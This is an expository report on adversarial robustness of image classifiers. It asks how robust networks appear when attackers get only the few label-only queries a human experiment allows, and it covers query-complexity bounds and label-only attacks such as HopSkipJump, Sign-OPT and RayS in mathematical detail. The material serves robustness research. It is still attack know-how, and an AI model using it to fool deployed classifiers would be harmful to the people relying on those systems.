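# How robust neural networks appear when attackers get only human-level access

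## Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "panda" or "school bus", to a picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of numerical weights adjusted during training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. The change is usually small, and often too small for a person to notice. Partly for that reason, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, treat adversarial examples as a way to see how human and machine vision differ.

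Comparing the robustness of neural networks and people can be unfair to the networks, because attackers can usually read a network's weights, but nobody can read a brain that way. An experimenter can only show people pictures and ask what is in them. A fairer comparison would measure how robust networks appear to an attacker with the same limited access.

The textbook case is a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled correctly and added a faint speckle to it. (GoogLeNet is a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.) The network then labelled the picture "gibbon". To a person the two photographs look the same: the speckle moved each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The recipe fits on one line:

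$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's weights, and J the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction.

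Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can fool a network by considering a single linear unit, which multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n while the change to each input stays at ε, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing the signs of the weights, because the effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out and change the sum very little.

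The definition requires only a mistake. People may be able to see the change, and they need not answer differently from the network. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) insist on this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, because otherwise an adversarial example for a person would be impossible by definition. To decide what counts as a mistake, they keep the label that people gave the clean picture and assume that a small enough change leaves it correct.

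### How large a change

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, and researchers mostly measure it with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole image, so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

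Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the customary reference budgets for pixel values running from 0 to 1. The budgets for ImageNet are 4/255 under ℓ∞ and 3.0 under ℓ2, and those for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, are 8/255 and 0.5. For comparison with the ℓ∞ budgets, an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour photograph changes each colour value by about 2/255.

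A robustness test is pointless if the attacker's budget for changing the image is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than half the range can turn any image a uniform grey.

### Standard and adversarial training

A standard network is a classifier trained only on ordinary images: the training procedure looks for weights that make the average loss on them small. An adversarially trained network learns from images that the trainer has perturbed to fool it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

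$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training nests one optimization problem inside another. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes the loss L on each image x. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses the weights θ to make the average loss under attack small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

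Adversarial training makes a network more robust to attack but less accurate on clean images. In 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images was 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network still labelled 45.8% of the images correctly.

### What the attacker gets to see

That attack was white-box, meaning the attacker had the network's weights and could use its gradients to compute which way to change each pixel.

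In a score-based attack, the attacker has no access to the model's weights but can submit images and read the confidence values it returns. Each submission is one query. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by making many small changes to an image and measuring how the scores change.

In a label-only attack, also called a "hard-label" or "decision-based" attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's top answer. Most small changes to the image reveal nothing, because the label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's answer switches.

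In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't query the target. They compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a network of their own that stands in for the target, and hope that the target makes the same mistake.

Transfer attacks don't quite fit at the end of this list. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks that don't use the target's weights. It sorts them by the queries and feedback the attacker gets, and separately by the quality and quantity of the attacker's initial data. An attacker who can't query the target but has a near copy of it may well be better off than one with a thousand queries and nothing else.

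Attacks that query the network can need many more queries when it returns less information. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked one ImageNet network with a fixed ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Their attacks were targeted, so the network had to return one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label, as in an untargeted attack. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the network returned all its scores, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million when it returned only the label. These figures are for 2018 methods, and researchers now test label-only attacks with far smaller query limits.

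### Three ways of keeping score

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may perturb them within a perturbation budget. Attack success rate is the share of images whose label the attack changes within both that budget and the query budget (the number of inputs the attacker may submit). For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) counts only the images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack.

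That small difference in the denominator can change which network ranks as more robust. Suppose network A labels 95% of clean images correctly and an attack flips half of those, while network B labels 80% correctly and the attack flips 45% of those. B has the lower attack success rate (45% against 50%), but A has the higher robust accuracy (47.5% against 44%).

Mean distortion suits attacks that start from a heavily altered picture the classifier already gets wrong and then shrink the alteration, as many label-only attacks do. These attacks succeed from the start, so a success rate is meaningful only once someone sets a limit on the distortion. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends reporting the mean or median distance to the adversarial examples found; a larger distance makes the target look more robust. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks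 with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the mean distortion over 1,000 images after fixed numbers of queries.

The results include a reversal, shown below in the mean ℓ2 distortions for two ImageNet classifiers under the same untargeted label-only attack, Sign-OPT. ResNet-101 is a convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer that processes the image in patches.

| Queries per image | ResNet-101 | ViT |
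|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.2 | 51.1 |
| 2,000 | 21.2 | 25.3 |
| 5,000 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

ViT looks clearly harder to fool at 1,000 queries, but by 5,000 the order has reversed by a small margin. Which model appears more robust therefore depends on how many queries the attacker is allowed.

The perturbation budget can also change how robust a defence appears. Scionis and colleagues found that when they moved ε away from the customary value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in an ℓ2 ranking. Dong and colleagues point out that a defence that falls after 100 attack steps has resisted more than one that falls after 10, although both end at zero accuracy. This difference matters a good deal for comparisons with people, because only a small query budget is available there.

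All these scores depend on the attack as well as the network. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, makes explicit that robust accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper bound on the true figure. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

### A person as the target

*RobustBench* ranks networks in the fully white-box setting. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues noted that many attack algorithms need the target's architecture and parameters, and so do not seem to apply to humans, because attackers have no similar access to the brain. They instead used a transfer attack, computing perturbations on ten networks and showing 38 people the perturbed pictures for about 63 milliseconds each. The perturbations influenced people's choices. Although people could not be attacked with the access that attackers of networks routinely get, a network's attacker can be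 limited to the access available in an experiment on people. This report calls that human-level access, and it involves four restrictions.

The attacker gets few queries, because people tire and their time costs money.

An attacker with human-level access gets only labels. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, human subjects pressed one of two buttons to choose between labels such as "cat" and "dog". An experimenter could also ask for a confidence rating, but a rough rating gives much less information than a precise score for every class.

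With such short exposures, the subjects misjudged some of the clean pictures too, so one wrong answer to a perturbed picture does not show that the perturbation caused the error.

People also change between queries, because they remember pictures they have already seen, get better at the task, and lose concentration. A network with fixed weights and no built-in randomness always returns the same label for the same picture. An attacker who works step by step relies on this consistency, because each step builds on earlier answers.

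Label-only attacks often use thousands of queries on a single image, whereas each subject in the 2018 study gave between 140 and 950 answers, spread over many images. Ma and colleagues allow up to 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, test targeted attacks at 500 to 5,000. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, treat fewer than 100 queries as a tight budget. Researchers compare attacks at these limits, and the attacks still fail on many images.

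A trial in the 2018 study lasted a little over three seconds, including the pause before the picture and the time to respond. At that pace, a person would need about four and a half hours without a break to answer 5,000 queries, all on variants of one picture. The 2.7 million queries in the 2018 label-only attack would take about a hundred days.

If an attacker working under these restrictions mostly fails, whether the network is robust depends on which of two meanings of "robust" we use.

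A network's measured robustness depends on the attacker, so it can rise even when the weights stay the same. For example, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that was 87.3% accurate on clean images. When they ran a seven-step attack using the network's own gradients, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. When they computed the attack on a separately trained copy and transferred it, accuracy was 64.2%, and with a copy trained only on ordinary images, it was 86.0%.

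Underlying vulnerability concerns the smallest perturbation that would change the network's answer to a given image, whether or not anyone can find it. For a fixed network that distance depends on the weights and the image alone. An attack can only report a distance at least as large, so taking information away from the attacker may widen the distance reported but cannot move the boundary. (For a target that answers with noise or drifts over time, the smallest perturbation has no clear meaning until one says how to average over its answers. People are targets of that kind.)

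Robustness is much harder to distinguish from the attacker's limited access in people than in neural networks. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why their pictures did not generally fool viewers who had unlimited time. Such viewers may be fundamentally more robust than networks, or they may be highly vulnerable to perturbations that nobody can compute from the networks now available.

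## What a few yes-or-no answers can reveal in theory

When an attacker with a small query budget fails, it would help to know how many more queries would have been enough. Experiments can show this only for known attacks, while a proof can cover every possible attack. So far, however, proofs exist only for very simple classifiers on artificial data.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box attacks as the two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries an attacker can make. An attacker with no queries knows nothing about the particular classifier, while one with unlimited queries can learn its answer at every point, which is as useful as having the classifier itself. They ask how many queries an attacker needs to do half as much damage as a white-box attacker.

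To define damage, take a classifier f with two classes and a random input X. The adversarial risk AR(f, ε) is the probability that some point within ℓ2 distance ε of X gets a label that is wrong for X. No attacker can do better than this, even with the weights and unlimited computing power. The query-limited attacker may ask q yes-or-no questions of the form "does f put this point in class 1?", choosing each in the light of earlier answers. It must then commit to a rule p that moves every possible input by at most ε. Write AR(f, p) for the share of inputs that end up with a wrong label under this rule. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker achieves

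$$AR(f, p) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, AR(f, \varepsilon)$$

with probability at least 0.99 over the random choice of training set.

This definition counts queries once for the whole distribution of inputs, not once per image, so after the last query the attacker can perturb any number of images. It fits an attacker who uses the queries to train a surrogate, the case Głuch and Urbanke had in mind. It is a worse fit for label-only attacks that start afresh on every image.

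The attacker in this definition knows the distribution of the data, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set or any random choices made during training. The definition is only useful if some of this information stays hidden, because an attacker who knew the training set of a deterministic algorithm could rerun the training and obtain the classifier without any queries. Label-only attackers in practice know much less, so a lower bound that holds against this attacker also holds against them. However, anyone can download public benchmarks such as ImageNet, so for many of the networks that researchers attack, only the randomness of training is hidden.

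### The entropy bound

Suppose training could have produced many different decision boundaries, and any one perturbation rule works against only a few of them. The attacker then has to ask enough questions to find out which kind of boundary it faces. Głuch and Urbanke turn this into a lower bound:

$$QC \;\ge\; \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{\displaystyle\sup_{p}\; \Pr\big[\,p \text{ does at least half the white-box damage}\,\big]}$$

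Here κ is the failure probability the attacker tolerates. The probability in the denominator is taken over training sets and the randomness of training, and the supremum picks out the single rule that works most often.

The proof is a counting argument. There are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers to q yes-or-no questions, so the attacker chooses among at most 2^q rules. If the best single rule works against a share s of the possible classifiers, then 2^q rules together work against a share of at most 2^q·s. To succeed at a rate of 1 − κ, the attacker therefore needs 2^q·s to be at least 1 − κ. For example, if no rule works against more than one classifier in a million, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 questions.

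"Entropy" here is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which boundary the training produced. Because the bound is logarithmic, it is useful only if training could produce an enormous variety of boundaries. To guarantee 5,000 queries, s must be around 2 to the power −5,000.

### Nearest neighbours and quadratic networks

In one of Głuch and Urbanke's examples, the variety comes from random local differences in the training data. The inputs lie on two parallel line segments of length m, one for each class, a distance z apart. The training set has about 2m random points, or about one per unit of length on each segment. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training point. It errs where the gap between training points on one segment is so long that the closest training point lies on the other segment.

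A white-box attacker with a budget of z/10 knows where the gaps are and can steer inputs into them. A query-limited attacker has to search for them, and finding one gap reveals almost nothing about the others. The number of queries therefore grows at least in proportion to m, the size of the training set. The proof covers an attacker who wants a share 1 − λ of the damage, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z, so it does not quite cover one who wants half. Some such condition is unavoidable because an attacker can do part of the damage without any queries by pushing every input straight towards the other segment.

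A linear classifier trained on the same data takes far fewer queries to attack. Its boundary is a straight line, so the attacker can find two points on the line by binary search and draw the rest, however large the training set was. A support vector machine, which places the line as far as possible from both classes, has a query complexity of zero because its line runs midway between the segments, where an attacker with a budget of z/10 cannot reach it. Even a white-box attacker can do no damage, so an attacker needs no queries to do half as much. A low query complexity is therefore a sign of vulnerability only if the adversarial risk is high.

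The other main example gets its variety from symmetry. The inputs lie on two spheres in d dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and a quadratic network has to tell the spheres apart. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid around the common centre. In an earlier experiment with d = 500 and a million training points, such a network reached an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, yet about half of all inputs were within 0.18 of a misclassified input.

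The spheres are symmetric, so the directions in which the ellipsoid crosses them are random, and the attacker has to find those directions. Głuch and Urbanke argue that this takes on the order of d queries for perturbations of size about 1/√d. They prove a narrower result for a simplified model, in which all the errors fill one round cap that covers 1% of a sphere and points in a random direction, and the attacker again aims to do nearly as much damage as a white-box attacker could. They only conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack.

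For the cap, they also give an attack that needs on the order of d queries. The attacker queries random points, averages the ones the classifier gets wrong, and pushes every input towards that average. For the real network, they expect an attack with about d² queries to exist, since about d² numbers completely describe an ellipsoid.

These results give no guarantee for image classifiers. The bound depends on the supremum over all perturbation rules, which Głuch and Urbanke calculate only for their artificial tasks. They also suspect that linear classifiers and neural networks are far less secure than nearest neighbours, because their boundaries have a simpler structure. "Order d" also leaves out a constant factor, and an attacker who wants to change the label of one photograph doesn't need a rule that covers every photograph.

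They do have one result that applies to a broad class of learning algorithms and ties the guarantee to accuracy:

$$QC \;\ge\; \log_2 \frac{\eta}{3\,C\,\delta}$$

In this formula, δ is the error rate, η is the adversarial risk, and C allows for errors being more frequent near the data than on it. With the quadratic network's figures (δ = 10⁻²⁰, η = ½) and the favourable value C = 1, the formula guarantees that an attacker needs about 64 queries. For a classifier that mislabels 10% of its inputs, it guarantees fewer than two, even if every input is vulnerable. The theorem therefore guarantees practically no protection for an image classifier with an ordinary error rate.

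### Attackers who must find everything

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a "perfect" adversary, which receives a set of points and must return an adversarial example for every point that has one. The number of label queries this takes can depend on the norm used to measure perturbations, even for very simple classifiers.

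If a classifier divides the plane along a straight line and the perturbation limit is 1 in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), five queries can determine whether an adversarial example exists. The allowed region around a point is a diamond, and any line that cuts into it cuts off at least one corner, so the attacker only needs to query the point and the four corners. Under the ℓ2 norm the region is a disc. A line can cut off a thin piece of the disc between any two queried points, so no finite number of queries is always enough. If the attacker accepts a radius 1% larger, 23 evenly spaced points on the larger circle are enough.

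Ashtiani and colleagues also describe a family of classifiers for which slack doesn't help. Each classifier gives one label everywhere except at a single point. That point is an adversarial example for inputs near it, but an attacker who sees only labels would have to query that exact point to find it, so the classifier can appear robust despite being vulnerable.

Their main theorem applies when a perfect adversary needs only a fixed number of queries per point, all within the allowed perturbations. Under some technical conditions, including that some classifier in the family makes no errors under attack, a learner can then find a robust classifier from roughly t log² t examples, where t = VC/ε². Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is, and ε is the error that the learner tolerates. It follows that, under these conditions, where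 robust learning takes very many examples, finding all the adversarial examples takes very many queries. Real label-only attacks miss many adversarial examples, and Ashtiani and colleagues left such imperfect attackers as an open question.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) studies a classifier that keeps learning while imperfect attackers target it. The number of successful attacks can't exceed the number of mistakes the learner could make on any sequence of examples arriving one at a time. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) lets the learner, rather than the attacker, query labels. Her classifiers are rules such as "answer yes if bits 2, 5 and 9 are all on", and the attacker may flip a limited number of bits. The number of examples needed for robust learning grows exponentially with that limit, even when the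 learner may ask for the labels of points near its training examples, which suggests that single labels give defenders little information too.

Counting in bits is more direct. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves, for language models, that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each answer gives about what the attacker wants to know. The top label of a 1,000-class classifier could in principle carry about 10 bits. Close to a boundary between two classes, only two labels come up, so each answer carries at most one bit. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) suggests that bounds like these could inform how many queries a company should allow each user.

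### How well one-bit answers estimate a gradient

Many label-only attacks (described in the next section) use most of their queries to estimate a gradient, and theory gives numerical results for this step. Ma and colleagues study attacks that search for the direction of the nearest decision boundary. Let g(θ) be the distance from the original image to the boundary in direction θ. The attacker wants the gradient of g, which shows how to turn θ to reduce the distance.

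One query gives the attacker one bit about that gradient: the sign of the slope of g along some direction u, but not its size. The attacker tilts θ slightly towards u, goes out exactly as far as the old boundary, and asks for the label. If the label is still correct, the boundary is farther away along the tilted direction, and tilting towards u was a mistake. If the label has changed, the boundary is nearer.

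The attacker does this for q random directions u₁, …, u_q, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, and adds them up with their signs:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla g(\theta)^{\top} u_i\big)\, u_i$$

The alignment of this estimate is the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The expected alignment follows in three steps.

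A random direction in d dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. The expected absolute cosine of the angle between them is Γ(d/2) / (Γ((d+1)/2)·√π), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d, this is about √(2/(πd)).

Knowing the signs, the attacker can make all q small components point the same way, so that they add up to about q·√(2/(πd)).

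The sum of q perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √q. Dividing by this length gives the cosine:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \;=\; \sqrt{q}\,\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\right)\sqrt{\pi}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

The middle expression is the exact form that Ma and colleagues prove. They assume that g is smooth at θ, the tilts are tiny, and the target always gives the same answer to the same picture. A later section covers answers that contain errors.

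The table gives the expected cosine for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (d = 150,528) and for a CIFAR-10 picture (d = 3,072).

| Queries | d = 150,528 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.204 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.455 |
| 2,400 | 0.101 | 0.705 |

With 200 queries on a photograph, the estimate points about 88 degrees away from the true gradient, and a useless estimate would be at 90 degrees. Increasing the cosine of that angle tenfold takes a hundred times as many queries. The cosine varies little by chance. Its standard deviation on a photograph, calculated from the mean square that Ma and colleagues also derive, is about 0.0016 regardless of the number of queries. If the busiest subject in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment had used all 950 answers on one photograph without a mistake, the expected cosine would have been about 0.06.

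The main obstacle is the number of dimensions, and getting only one bit per answer adds surprisingly little difficulty. An attacker who could measure the exact slope along each of the q directions would reach a cosine of about √(q/d), only 1.25 times as high as the label-only attacker's. The label-only attacker can match that with about 1.6 times as many directions. In the 2018 attacks by Ilyas and colleagues, going from full scores to labels alone multiplied the queries by more than 200. Most of that increase must have had other causes. For one thing, the formula assumes the attacker is already on the boundary, so it doesn't count the queries needed to get there and stay there.

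### Why a poor estimate can be enough

An attack can succeed with estimates this bad because it takes many steps, and each step only needs to go slightly downhill. Suppose the attacker moves a distance η along an estimate with cosine γ. The gain is proportional to ηγ, but the curvature of g reduces it by an amount proportional to η². With the best choice of η, the net gain is proportional to γ², which averages roughly 2q/(πd), so the expected gain is proportional to q. Progress therefore depends on the total number of queries relative to d, and one step based on 200 queries should take the attacker about as far as ten steps based on 20 queries each.

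This leaves out the extra queries each step needs to find the boundary again and choose the step length, and it treats the curvature as constant. In practice, the batch size does make some difference. When Ma and colleagues varied q in one of their attacks, small batches did better early on and worse later.

The steps add up over thousands of queries. Against Swin, an image transformer, the mean ℓ2 distortion reached by Sign-OPT, which uses this kind of estimate, fell from 86.4 after 1,000 queries to 20.7 after 5,000 and 9.9 after 10,000. The last figure is below the success threshold that Ma and colleagues use for ImageNet, √(0.001d), or 12.3 for photographs of this size, but it is still more than three times the customary budget of 3.0.

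How much alignment an attacker needs also depends on how close the boundary is. If the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance r, a straight path with cosine γ reaches it after a distance of r/γ. With a budget of 3.0 and a standard network whose r is 0.1, a cosine of 1/30 is enough, and by the formula a single estimate from about 260 queries provides it. If adversarial training has moved the boundary out to r = 1, the attacker needs a cosine of 1/3, which takes about 26,000 queries. These distances are illustrative, and real boundaries curve. But the square in the formula suggests that a tenfold difference in underlying vulnerability could appear as a hundredfold difference in the number of queries an attacker needs. Even the standard network would look robust to an attacker with only 50 queries.

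### Searching fewer dimensions

If d is the main obstacle, the attacker can try to search fewer dimensions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, and an attacker may bet that smooth changes spread over many pixels affect the classifier more than fine speckle does. A common tool is the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The attacker draws random directions only from the coarse, low-frequency patterns. The number of patterns kept, k, is the effective dimension of the search.

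The same derivation then works inside the smaller space. Let ρ be the cosine between the true gradient and its closest match among the smooth patterns. The expected alignment becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \;\approx\; \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi k}}$$

and this beats the full search whenever ρ² is larger than k/d. Suppose the attacker keeps 56 by 56 patterns per colour channel, so that k = 9,408, a sixteenth of d. The restriction pays off if the smooth patterns contain more than a sixteenth of the gradient's squared length. If they contain half of it, 200 queries give a cosine of about 0.08 instead of 0.03, as much as 1,600 queries would give in the full space.

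Searching a smaller space also limits the attack, because no estimate there can have a cosine above ρ. If the boundary is flat, the nearest point that smooth changes can reach is 1/ρ times as far away as the true nearest point. Restricted attacks should therefore do better at small query budgets and worse at large ones. In one example from the comparison by Ma and colleagues, SurFree, an attack that searches among cosine patterns, reached a mean distortion of 19.0 on the ViT classifier after 2,000 queries, against 25.3 for Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries, SurFree was at 6.3 and Sign-OPT at 4.6. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the restriction may not fully explain these results.

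Cosine patterns are one of several choices. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also describes an attack that searches a low-dimensional latent space, where a short list of numbers represents a whole image.

The restriction would have to be drastic for an attacker who can make only as many queries as a person could. With 10 by 10 patterns per colour channel, k is 300, and 200 error-free answers would give a cosine of about 0.65ρ. But ρ is likely to be small when the patterns are so coarse, and the nearest smooth change that alters the answer may then be far too large to count as a small perturbation.

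## How label-only attacks work

Most label-only attacks start from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong. The attacker then makes it more like the original photograph while checking that the label stays wrong.

There are two main kinds of label-only attack. In boundary attacks, the attacker moves a picture along the decision boundary. In ray attacks, the attacker draws a straight line outwards from the original picture and turns it to find the direction where the boundary is nearest.

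### From a random walk to an estimated slope

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack to work well on networks trained on ImageNet. The attacker starts with an image whose pixel values are all random, and draws a new one if the classifier gives it the same label as the original image.

In each step, the attacker first adds a small random change and rescales the result so that the picture stays exactly as far from the original as before. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the picture slightly closer to the original and checks the label again. The attacker keeps only the changes that leave the label wrong.

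The attacker also uses the answers to choose the step lengths. Up close, a smooth boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all short sideways moves should keep the label wrong. If far fewer do, the moves are too long and the attacker shortens them. The attacker adjusts the step towards the original in a similar way, and stops when that step is close to zero.

This method wastes information, because a rejected move costs a query and has no influence on the next one. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected moves too. Their attack, HopSkipJump, repeats three operations:

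1. Find the boundary. The attacker blends the current picture with the original and uses binary search to find the blend at which the label changes, stopping just on the wrong-label side.
2. Probe around that point. The attacker adds many tiny random changes, one at a time, and notes which of them keep the label wrong. The answers give an estimate of the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it.
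3. Step away from the boundary along the estimated normal. In round t, the attacker first tries a step as long as the distance to the original divided by √t, then halves it until the label is wrong.

The estimate in the second operation is a weighted sum of the probes:

$$v = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi_b - \bar{\phi}\big)\,u_b$$

Here u₁, …, u_B are random vectors of length 1, and φ_b is +1 if the label stays wrong after a small move along u_b and −1 if it becomes correct. The picture lies slightly on one side of the boundary, which makes one value of φ_b more common than the other. Subtracting the average, φ̄, corrects for this.

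After stepping away from the boundary, the attacker uses binary search to find where the line from the new point back to the original crosses it. This crossing is usually closer to the original than the previous one. The steps stop helping once the line to the original meets the boundary at right angles, as it does at the nearest point. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two classes and exact normals, the procedure converges to such a point. That point may be the nearest only in its neighbourhood, and a different start could lead to a closer one.

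With the same number of queries, HopSkipJump found adversarial images much closer to the originals than the Boundary Attack's random walk did. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 distance after 1,000 queries was 9.8 with HopSkipJump and 36.9 with the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.84 and 2.7.

HopSkipJump needs a precise binary search. In d dimensions, a random probe of length δ moves the picture only about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. If the picture is farther from the boundary than that, nearly all the probes get the same label and the estimate is useless. Chen and colleagues set δ to the distance from the original picture divided by d, so the search must locate the boundary to within that distance divided by d√d, which is one part in 58 million for a 224-by-224 colour photograph.

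These probes are too small to show to a person. At a typical starting distance of 50 from the original, each probe changes a colour value by less than a millionth of its range. The smallest step in an 8-bit image file is more than 4,000 times as large, so rounding would remove nearly all of the change. Testing HopSkipJump on people, or on any classifier that accepts only 8-bit files, would require much larger probes.

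### Turning a ray

Ray attacks go back to Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*. A label either changes or stays the same, so it has no slope for an attacker to follow. They replaced it with a quantity that does, the boundary distance g(θ) from the previous section:

$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 \;:\; f\Big(x_0 + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big) \neq y_0\Big\}$$

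Here f is the classifier, x₀ the original image and y₀ the correct label. Turning the ray slightly usually changes g only a little, even for classifiers built from decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

To measure g for a new direction, the attacker moves outward in equal steps until the label changes, then locates the boundary by binary search. Binary search alone isn't reliable over a long distance, because the label may change more than once along the ray. After a small change in direction, the boundary should be near its old position, so the attacker moves in or out by 1% at a time until the label changes, then uses binary search within that last step.

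In their attack, called OPT, the attacker turns the ray slightly in a random direction u, measures the new distance, and multiplies u by the measured slope:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u, \qquad \beta = 0.005$$

OPT estimates the gradient by averaging over 20 random directions. Each direction needs its own binary search, and OPT took about 71,000 queries per image to reach an average ℓ2 distance of 7.0 on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

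A year later, *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) dropped the binary searches for the random directions. It instead used the trick from the previous section, which takes one query and gives only the sign of the slope. The saved queries let the attacker try many more directions, and Sign-OPT uses 200 per estimate.

The formulas from the previous section can be used to estimate how many queries this exchange saves. Suppose measuring g after a small turn takes 12 queries, two to bracket the boundary and ten to halve a 1% interval until the error is about one part in 100,000. OPT then needs 240 queries to measure 20 exact slopes, and on a photograph the resulting gradient estimate has a cosine of about 0.012 with the true gradient. Using the same 240 queries to measure signs gives a cosine of about 0.032. Since progress grows with the square of the cosine, the attacker should need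 between seven and eight times fewer queries with signs. In experiments, Cheng and colleagues found a reduction of five to ten times.

A variant called SVM-OPT was designed to get more out of the same answers. Each answer shows which side of a plane the gradient lies on, and SVM-OPT finds the shortest vector that satisfies all these constraints by a fixed margin. It performed about as well as the simple sum. This isn't surprising, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and if they were exactly perpendicular, the two methods would give the same vector.

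### Flipping blocks of signs

When the perturbation budget is an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can stop estimating gradients. The fast attack on the panda photograph in the first section moved every pixel value up or down by the full ε. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) likewise considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, partly because strong white-box attacks mostly produce perturbations of this form. The attacker then has to choose a sign for each of the 150,528 colour values.

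RayS starts with a direction that is +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole picture evenly. The attacker flips the signs in one block of values and checks the new direction with a single query at the best distance found so far. If the label is correct there, the boundary in the new direction is farther away, and the attacker drops the flip without measuring the distance. If the label is wrong, the attacker keeps the flip and uses a binary search to find the new, shorter distance.

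The attacker first flips all the signs at once, then those in each half of the list of values, then each quarter, and so on. Flipping large blocks of signs works because neighbouring pixels often need to move the same way. Flipping the signs one at a time would eventually reach a direction that no single flip could improve, but even one pass would take at least 150,528 queries.

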